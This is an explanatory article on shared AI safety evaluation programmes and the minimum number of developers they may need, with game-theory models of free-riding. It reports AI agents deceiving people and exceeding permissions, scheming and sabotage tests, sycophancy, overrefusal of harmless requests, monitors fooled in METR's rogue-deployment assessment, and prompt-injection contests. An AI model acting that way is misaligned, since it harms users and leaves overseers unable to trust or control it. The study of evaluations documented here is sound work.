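# Shared AI safety evaluation programmes that need a minimum number of developers

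## What is a shared safety evaluation programme, and why can it need a minimum number of developers?

In a shared safety evaluation programme, several AI developers have their models tested for safety under common terms, by each other or by a third party. Some of these programmes are worth running or joining only if enough developers take part. Their organisers may therefore set a participation threshold, which is the minimum number, share or set of developers that must join before the programme starts or its duties apply.

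Suppose five companies are each about to release a new AI model, and one team of outside specialists could test all five models beforehand. Each company that joins must give the testers its unreleased model, delay its launch by three weeks, and risk the testers finding and publishing something embarrassing. Each would accept this if the other four did, but none wants to join alone, because the others would then launch on time with nothing on record about their own models' faults. So all five models are released with only their makers' own testing, even though every company would have preferred the shared test.

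Developers might solve this problem by promising to join "if at least three others do". As of December 2026, no AI testing programme appears to have published such a threshold, so most reasoning about thresholds is based on economic theory and experience in other fields.

### What a safety evaluation measures, and who runs it

In an evaluation, researchers typically give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations test what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and others examine the company's own safety procedures. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that earlier tests mostly treated a model as a chatbot answering a user. Current models also work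 as agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and testing an agent means building an environment for it to act in.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, describes its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated question sets are cheap and cover many topics. Agent tasks might require a model to find a "flag" that testers have hidden in a computer system. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses before others do. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

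A score from any of these means little without a baseline, which is the score of human experts or other models on the same tasks. It also depends on elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra training or added tools to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who rush elicitation get a score that understates the model's ability. The institute therefore plans its tests in three tiers. Light automated tests take a few days to run, standard tests with manual work take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks.

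Outside testers often get less than that. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four, according to NPR. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Even a long test has limits. The institute considered the science too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe, and evaluators told NPR that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them.

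AI developers still do much of their safety testing themselves, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer, such as a government institute, nonprofit or consultancy, that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, expects these evaluators to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that people outside the companies have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

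A developer can have outsiders test its models without joining a shared programme. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different job and different access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to staff, systems and unreleased models. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access narrow, and OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. OpenAI is the only developer that agreed to these terms, so they don't bind its rivals. Common terms would look more like the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose signatories want every frontier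 developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability) to accept the same minimum of independence and openness.

### Four forms

In reciprocal testing, developers test each other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025) reports that the two companies did this in 2025. Two developers are enough to start, but the number of tests grows quickly as more join. If each of n developers tests every other developer's model, the programme needs n(n − 1) tests, which is two for a pair and twenty for a group of five. Each company also has to give direct competitors access to its model.

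Pooled testing by a third party avoids both difficulties. Five developers need only five rounds of testing, and only the evaluator sees everything. The AI Security Institute does something similar. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems and presents aggregated results, which the institute warns are not meant to compare models or developers.

An open red-teaming contest invites the public to attack several firms' models at once, for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with 22 models from eight developers and a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. Automated systems judged the attempts first, and experts from the UK institute were available for appeals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest,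 in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers gave each model a random false name, different for each contestant, so that nobody could target a particular company. Afterwards, each partner laboratory received the attack data on its own models and on openly released ones, and the British and American government institutes received all of the data.

A shared standards body can certify testers instead of testing models itself. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with its main rivals, Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards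 Authority for Frontier AI*. The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, people familiar with the plan said in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to a fuller account in Chinese by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would accredit auditors, write rules for incident reports and support outside tests before release. The founders had not decided on the membership rules or whether SAFA would test models itself.

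### Five reasons why numbers can matter

A shared programme needs a minimum number of developers only in two situations. In the first, its value jumps once a certain number join, so starting with fewer wastes effort. In the second, as with the five companies above, the common test may be valuable at any size, but each developer's decision to join depends on what the others do. If instead each new participant adds a little value and none is waiting for the others, a minimum would only delay useful work, and it makes sense to start with whoever is willing. It therefore matters which of the following reasons a programme's founders have in mind.

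A shared programme can reveal failures common to several models. A developer that tests only its own model can find a weakness but cannot tell whether the whole industry has it. This matters to a hospital that keeps a second supplier's model in reserve, for example, because the reserve is of little use if the same trick defeats both models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families, and the organisers of the 2025 contest warned of "correlated failures" for the same reason. However, contestants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on the next, which makes weaknesses look more widely shared than they otherwise would.

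The value of looking for common failures jumps when a second developer joins, then rises gradually as more do. It also depends on how varied the models are. In the 2025 contest, models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, so organisers learn less from a sixth model by a participating developer than from the first model by a new one. Organisers can look for common failures in openly released models without anyone's agreement, and Dziemian and colleagues' 13 models included some of these. Participation matters most for unreleased models and internal information, and even there, finding common failures is a reason to require two developers but hardly more.

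A shared programme also makes results comparable. Testing conditions now vary widely. SecureBio had four business days, while the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside tester of GPT-5 was between two and three weeks (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Some testers work with the model as customers get it, others with the safety filters off or with a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Nobody can sensibly rank two models on scores from such different conditions. Common terms solve this problem for the developers that accept them. Even one developer's result has some value, because it can be compared with human baselines, and each developer that joins can be compared with all those already in the programme. The benefit therefore grows gradually. It could conceivably jump if customers or governments began to treat the common test as normal and to question companies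 that had not taken it, but nobody has measured how many developers that would take.

Fixed costs can also create a minimum number of developers. Before testing its first model, an evaluator has to write tasks, recruit experts for baselines and build software. For example, the AI Security Institute's chemistry and biology question sets contain over 280 open-ended questions each, with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison. Such a set can be reused for later models. If preparation costs F and each model costs a further v to test, n developers that share the bill pay F/n + v each. With invented figures of 10 million for F and 1 million for v, a single developer pays 11 million, two pay 6 million each, five pay 3 million and ten pay 2 million. Each additional developer saves the others less, and the tenth lowers their bills by only about 0.1 million each. Because the savings are gradual,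 they create a minimum only if there is a limit on what each developer will pay. If that limit is 3 million, the programme needs at least five developers.

This reason is weaker when somebody else pays, as often happens now. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and METR, an American nonprofit, takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to models. But people are still scarce. Evaluators have limited money, staff and time, according to a discussion published by the institute. Elicitation also takes new work for every model, so a team of fixed size that accepts more developers may test each of them less well.

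Pooling results can hide how each company performed, but only if at least three take part. Suppose the evaluator publishes only the average rate at which attacks succeeded. With one participant, the average is that company's result. With two, outsiders learn little, but each participant can work out the other's result. If one company's models failed 2% of the time and the average is 5%, the other's failed 8% of the time. With three, each participant learns only the average of the other two, unless two of them share their results and calculate the third. If the organisers fear that two participants will collude, they need at least four. Beyond these minimums, the protection increases gradually as more companies join.

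Pooling results can fail to hide which developer a finding concerns, however many developers take part. If only one participant sells an agent that operates a computer screen, a reported failure of such agents identifies that participant. Pooling also protects nobody when a finding applies to every system. The AI Security Institute, for example, reports that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so readers know that each one had them. Anonymity also conflicts with letting readers compare models. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names from the contestants but published the results by name, from a 0.5% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

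The remaining reason, which is holding up the five companies, is that no participant should bear delay or bad publicity that its rivals escape. The burden on a company shrinks as its competitors join, and a close rival's decision matters far more than that of a company in another market. The burden may fall all at once when the last close rival signs. Recent agreements suggest that companies still have this concern. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that six companies, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had accepted the same deadline of 31 December for hiring an external auditor, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement sets common dates but no common test. The Paris call of November 2026, under which ten AI companies accept some independent testing, went ahead without Google and Meta, and BetaKit's *Government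 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* expresses doubt about how much it can achieve without wider support. Waiting for every company to join could take a long time, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

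Of the five reasons for a minimum, the risk that rivals avoid evaluation by staying out is the strongest reason to set it above three developers. Anonymity justifies a small minimum, and cost-sharing justifies one only where developers pay for the programme and their budgets limit what they can contribute.

### Enough to start, enough to publish, enough to stay bound

A requirement for four developers can mean at least three things. It can mean that testing will not start until four have joined, which protects early joiners from bearing the costs alone. It can mean that the evaluator will publish nothing until it has results from four, which protects their identities. Or it can mean that the participants' duties last only while four remain. A clause that ends or suspends those duties when participation falls below the threshold is called a lapse clause.

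A programme can set different minimum numbers for starting, publishing results and continuing. The five companies might agree to start with four members, publish pooled results once three models have been tested, and release everyone from the agreement if fewer than three companies remain. Building the tests is a one-off cost, so once they are built, the programme can afford to continue with fewer members than it needed to start. Rivalry may still prevent this, because a single departure can put the remaining members back at a competitive disadvantage.

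Evaluation programmes can start testing well before they publish results. The AI Security Institute began testing in 2023 and says it at first shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. It published its first public trends report about two years later, and did not name a minimum number of developers that had to be in the pool first. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each company separately and then combine the results into public, industry-wide assessments. It has since run pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR can assess any one of these companies without deciding how many it needs to include before publishing an assessment as "industry-wide".

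All of these thresholds are numbers of developers. "Threshold" also has an older use in AI safety. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model crosses one, the developer must apply safeguards and evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer has this duty whether or not any other company has signed anything.

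A single rule can use both kinds of threshold. Under the plans for SAFA, Meta and many developers of open models would probably not take part in the first round of evaluations, but could join once their models reached a certain level of capability. If a programme required, say, three quarters of all developers above that level to join, the level would be its capability threshold and three quarters would be its participation threshold. The programme could then fall below its minimum without losing a member, if a company outside it trained a model that passed the capability threshold.

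## What have developers' joint tests done and found so far?

AI developers have taken part in joint safety tests since 2023. In 2025 two rivals tested each other's models. Government institutes and nonprofits have recruited developers one at a time, and contest organisers have let the public attack several companies' models. None of these tests had a published minimum number of developers. Many of the results are private or hard to compare.

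### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Each company also tested its own models, so both reports cover the same six: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The Claude models can do this or answer directly.

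All six models were already on the market. The testers used the companies' public APIs, which let other firms' software use the models. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its model, because they would have blocked test questions. The results therefore describe the models themselves. The ChatGPT and Claude apps can add further instructions and filters, so people using them might see different behaviour.

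In Anthropic's most laborious test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests played the user in thousands of simulated conversations with the models being tested, based on about 250 short scenarios. A second copy of Claude scored the replies and was almost never told which model had written them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly dangerous requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 sometimes helped too but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious, although o3 also refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

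Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the more worrying cases, a model at first questioned a user's apparent delusions, then began to encourage them a few turns later. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to this. Anthropic judged overall that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but results varied between its tests. o4-mini cooperated with misuse more than the Claude models did, and o3 did no better than Claude when a different automated tester ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model.

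OpenAI tested whether a model follows the instructions of the business that deploys it when a user pushes against them. The two Claude models did very well and matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. OpenAI also tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give answers that its safety training should prevent. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions, in roughly 20 variations. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader.

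On factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 answered much more often. On a test about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more. The remaining tests, designed with Apollo Research, checked for scheming by placing an AI agent in 13 simulated situations where it had a reason to break a rule and lie about it afterwards. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on did worse.

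### How far the two companies' results can be compared

Neither company presented its results as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and Bowman and colleagues preferred broad impressions to precise numbers. Bowman's team ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, where tool commands appeared as ordinary text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because of this format. The software also discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most.

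These handicaps can make a model look safer than it is. In one test, an agent had to do an ordinary task and also complete a harmful one without a monitoring system noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often, so their raw scores made them look more dangerous. But most of the difference came from how well each model could use Anthropic's software, since a model that uses its tools poorly will also fail at sabotage.

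OpenAI's tests had a different bias, because its red-teamers had found many of the hardest prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. It had also developed almost all the scheming situations using its smaller reasoning models. Such prompts expose the original target's weaknesses and can miss another model's, so Claude's good scores on resisting users are less impressive than they look. Anthropic also switched off Claude's extended reasoning in the main automated test, whereas OpenAI left it on in most cases.

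### What two participants could and could not show

The exercise found sycophancy in models from both companies, so neither could attribute it to something peculiar to its own training. It also gave each company an outside check on its work. OpenAI had already found internally that its reasoning models were more robust than its other models, and Anthropic's results supported this. Anthropic also tested for behaviour that OpenAI did not usually study, such as models reporting wrongdoing to the press on their own initiative.

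The exercise could not show how common these problems were among other developers. It was also poorly suited to settling disagreements about results, because each model had only one outside tester. In a group of three, every model would have two outside testers, who could check each other's findings. This is a modest reason to want at least three developers in reciprocal testing, though it does not apply if an independent evaluator runs the tests.

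The exercise also revealed little about whether rivals would accept a much more demanding programme, such as one that delayed launches or published faults in a company's newest model. The companies tested models that were already public, so the tests didn't delay any launches. By the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, and both companies could report that the newer model had improved on some of the faults. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings.

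The companies also differed on how much work the tests took. OpenAI found them fairly straightforward to run and thought standard software would make later rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination takes substantial logistical work, and they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. Their doubts apply more strongly to a larger group, which would need many more such tests.

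### Government testing, one agreement at a time

The American government has brought in more developers by making a separate agreement with each. Its testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now usually called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

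NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early joint test by American and British government institutes. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, each institute tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology and software development, and they gave OpenAI their findings. They compared o1 with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although the evaluators worked together, they examined only one developer's new model.

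The two institutes got different results when they tested o1's hacking ability. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. A single evaluator would have reported only one of these results. However, the ten-point gap in the American test amounts to only four challenges, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

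The results had other limits. The institutes had to adapt their software because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools. They also had limited time and called their findings preliminary. The British institute did not publish its biology results, so the public biology results come only from the American tests.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can see what the models can do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other parts of government may take part.

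CAISI thus took 21 months to go from two developers to five. The five do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described them as all five major frontier laboratories. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

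Neither NIST's announcement nor the press reports mention a developer that made its agreement conditional on others signing. There are several likely reasons. Each evaluation is useful to the government on its own, so CAISI could start with two companies and add the rest later. Most results stay private, so signing doesn't expose a company to bad publicity that its rivals might avoid. Refusing may also have looked risky, since Tom's Hardware notes that reports had emerged a day before the May announcement that the administration was considering a compulsory review before release.

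Separate agreements also keep one company's disputes from affecting the others. When CAISI announced the new agreements, Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk, and two lawsuits were unresolved. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement, and three more companies signed despite the dispute. In a programme that needed a minimum number of developers, a dispute that drove one out might have ended the programme for all of them.

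The public gets limited information from this testing. NIST gives the number of evaluations but doesn't list the models or their results, and no regular report covers all the developers. The companies can't see much of each other's testing either. For example, OpenAI cannot tell from the public announcements whether xAI gave CAISI a model without safeguards, how long the testers had it, or what xAI changed afterwards. A company that will accept strict testing only if its rivals do gets little assurance from knowing only that they have agreements.

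Outside organisations supply some of the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the leading companies and includes a survey with six questions about external testing before deployment, though the answers are the companies' own accounts. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, and OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because its evaluations were broader. In July 2026, NIST introduced a more direct comparison, a platform called AI Technology Evaluation that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

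CAISI's work also depends heavily on one government. In May 2026 the centre still had no permanent basis in law. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it. By November the centre had apparently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers that rely on the centre to treat them all alike have reason to worry about this.

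### One evaluator, several developers

The closest thing so far to a pooled assessment is METR's first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR, a nonprofit, carried out the assessment in February and March 2026, while Meta was still outside the government's arrangement.

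METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It first examined what the agents could do, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. When results were easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

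METR then looked for signs that agents would misbehave if they could. It collected incidents from published reports and its own tests, and the companies told it privately about others. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

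Lastly, METR studied whether the companies would catch such behaviour. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, the software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also read the researcher's notes, as it can read an AI agent's written reasoning. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

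METR's joint assessment is the best evidence so far that including several developers can produce something that testing one cannot. METR could give a general estimate of the risk inside leading companies, and the companies could report incidents to it without making them public. METR says it could drop the caveats of its earlier work because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. It is hard to tell which mattered more. Four shallow assessments might have supported a weaker conclusion than two thorough ones. The depth of access was also uneven, because the exercise inside a company's systems took place only at Anthropic.

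METR has not said that it needed four companies, or that any of them joined on condition that the others did. Microsoft, xAI and Amazon were not among the four.

METR's next major report covered only Anthropic. Published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation, it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main estimate was that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used Anthropic's own version of a public index, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI or Google is speeding up by a similar amount.

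Anthropic accepted this scrutiny alone, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It gave METR sensitive data and interviews with its researchers, but redacted much of the report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to speed up AI development. He also said the investigation was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. So at least one developer will sometimes submit to an outside assessment without waiting for its rivals, but it may withhold the information that would help them most.

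METR also tests some models without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers were not involved. Without the developer's help, METR does not get the kind of private incident reports that were central to its assessment of the four companies.

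METR also struggles to hire enough researchers, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes, as reported in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Requiring six companies to join before a programme can start would be of little use if the evaluator could properly examine only three.

### Public contests and the Frontier Model Forum

Contests have brought together more developers than most other joint tests. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 visitors attacked language models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to try to make them misbehave. The organisers did not tell visitors which company's model they were attacking. Each company risked some embarrassment, but shared that risk with seven others and did not have to delay a launch.

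The 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute was much larger. It tested models as agents in 44 scenarios that imitated real uses. More than 60,000 attacks, about 3% of all attempts, made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing data it should have protected. This rate understates the risk, because an attacker can make many attempts with little effort and usually needs only one success. When the organisers reused the successful attacks in a benchmark, nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

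A contest like this can work with whichever companies are willing. It is good for finding ways to trick a model, but the public can't learn from it what a company's unreleased models can do or how well the company supervises them.

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't appear to have published a test of several members' models under common terms, though it would seem a natural host for one because its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Having enough developers in the same organisation has not been sufficient to produce such a test. The Forum has mainly worked on funding and information-sharing. In October 2023 its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, partly to pay for better ways of testing models. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about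 vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Three of its members are now planning a separate body, SAFA.

The table lists the main joint tests and the conditions, if any, on taking part.

| Programme | Participants | Notable absentees | Condition on participation | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON contest, 2023 | Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Chinese developers | No published minimum | Overall findings |
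| US and UK test of o1, 2024 | OpenAI, with two government institutes as testers | Not applicable: one developer's new model | None published | Summary and technical report, without the British biology results |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 to 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Meta, as of June 2026 | None published; separate agreement with each developer | Number of evaluations and some individual results |
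| OpenAI and Anthropic exercise, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Meta, xAI | Each company tested the other's models | Two parallel reports, with results by model |
| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | 22 models from eight developers | None identified | No published minimum | Numbers of attacks and successes, and comparisons of models |
| METR Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Microsoft, xAI, Amazon | No published minimum | One report with joint conclusions |

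## Why would a developer wait for others before joining?

A developer that joins a shared testing programme bears the full cost of taking part, but its rivals get much of the benefit. If the tests prevent a serious AI accident, for example, every developer avoids the stricter laws and lost customers that might have followed. A developer might therefore stay out and hope that others do the work. Or it might be willing to join but doubt that enough others will. A participation threshold works differently in these two cases, as an example with six developers shows.

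### Six developers

Suppose a developer loses 3 by joining, through delay, staff time and the risk of bad publicity. If the programme runs, each of the six developers, member or not, gains 1 for every member. With four members, each developer gains 4, but only the members bear the loss of 3.

| Number of members | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no members | 0 |
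| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | no outsiders |

Joining costs a developer 3 and adds only 1 to the benefit it receives, whether it joins alone or after others. Each developer is therefore better off by 2 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although each would gain 3 if all six joined.

Economists call this a free-rider problem. With these numbers it is also a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but all do worse than if they had all cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the pressure on AI companies not to slow down. American laboratories and policymakers feared that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone.

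Now suppose the developers can sign an agreement that takes effect only if at least four of them sign. If fewer do, the programme never starts and nobody pays. When exactly four have signed, each is pivotal, meaning that its departure alone would take the programme below its threshold. A member gains 1 by staying and gets 0 by leaving, so it stays. The two outsiders each get 4 without paying. If one joined, it would get 5 and pay 3, leaving it with 2, so both stay out.

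The threshold has produced a four-member programme where there was none before, but it has also created a conflict over who joins, because each developer would rather be one of the two outsiders than one of the four members. Nothing in the example favours any of the 15 possible groups of four, and if every developer waits for four others to sign, nobody will.

A larger membership does not last under this rule. If all six developers signed, each would gain 3, but any one could leave and gain 5 from the programme run by the other five. A second could then leave and raise its gain from 2 to 4. Departures stop at four members because another would end the programme. The six developers then gain 12 in total, compared with 18 if all had stayed.

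With a threshold of six, no developer can benefit without joining, because the programme runs only if all six join. If the other five sign, a developer gains 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the developer gets 0 either way. A conditional promise to join is never worse than refusing, and is sometimes better. This assumes that the other five would give up the programme if one developer left, even though they would still gain 2 each by continuing.

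The drawback is that any single developer can stop the programme, whether it has a serious objection, sees no value in the tests, or wants concessions before it signs. A developer that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too, so all six may still refuse.

### When only trust is missing

Suppose instead that only members benefit. For example, the evaluator might give its attack data only to them, or large customers might buy only from developers that had taken the tests. A developer that joins alone still loses 2. But once three developers have joined, a fourth gains 1 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it wants to join. A fifth would gain 2, and a sixth 3.

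This is a pure assurance problem: each developer prefers to join once enough others have, and the only obstacle is a lack of trust. The six developers can get stuck outside the programme, but if all of them join, none wants to leave. A threshold of four is enough to bring in all six, because a developer that signs loses nothing if too few sign and gains at least 1 if enough do. In the free-rider version, the same threshold left two developers outside.

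Most real programmes would probably fall between these extremes, with outsiders getting some fraction s of the benefit that members get. When all six developers have joined, each gains 3 by staying and would get 5s by leaving, so each prefers to stay if s is below 0.6. More generally, a member of a group of m prefers to stay when s is less than (m − 3)/(m − 1), even if the programme would continue without it. This limit is one third for a group of four and one half for a group of five.

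In this example, organisers can keep all six developers in the programme by reserving more than 40% of the benefit for members. Withholding the details of a dangerous flaw from outsiders would strengthen the incentive to join but leave the outsiders' customers exposed. A certificate or faster access to the evaluator would be a safer reward.

### Which problem do AI developers face?

Developers' stated reasons for waiting are weak evidence, because a free-rider and a willing but distrustful developer would both say they can't act alone. Offering a developer two versions of the same agreement would be more informative: one that requires all six developers to join, and one that needs only four others. A developer that would sign the first but not the second probably wants the benefits without contributing. One that needs only reassurance would sign either.

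No AI developer appears to have publicly faced such a choice, but some have had to decide whether to join after their rivals had. By May 2026 five leading developers had testing agreements with the American government, and in June Meta still had none. If Meta had been waiting only for its rivals, their signatures should have reassured it. Meta may have been free-riding, but it had given METR access to its internal models earlier that year, and it may have thought the government's tests had little value or disliked the terms. It also could not easily check what its rivals had agreed to in practice.

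It would also help to know how much a developer gains from its own participation, regardless of what its rivals do. If joining brought a private benefit of 2.5 in the six-developer example, even the first developer to join would have a net gain of 0.5, so the programme would not need a threshold.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such benefits are real. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract commercial pressure to cut corners. He has an obvious interest in this account, and he doesn't say how burdensome a practice can be before rivals stop copying it. He also asks for legislation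 covering every frontier developer, which suggests that he doesn't expect recruitment to be enough.

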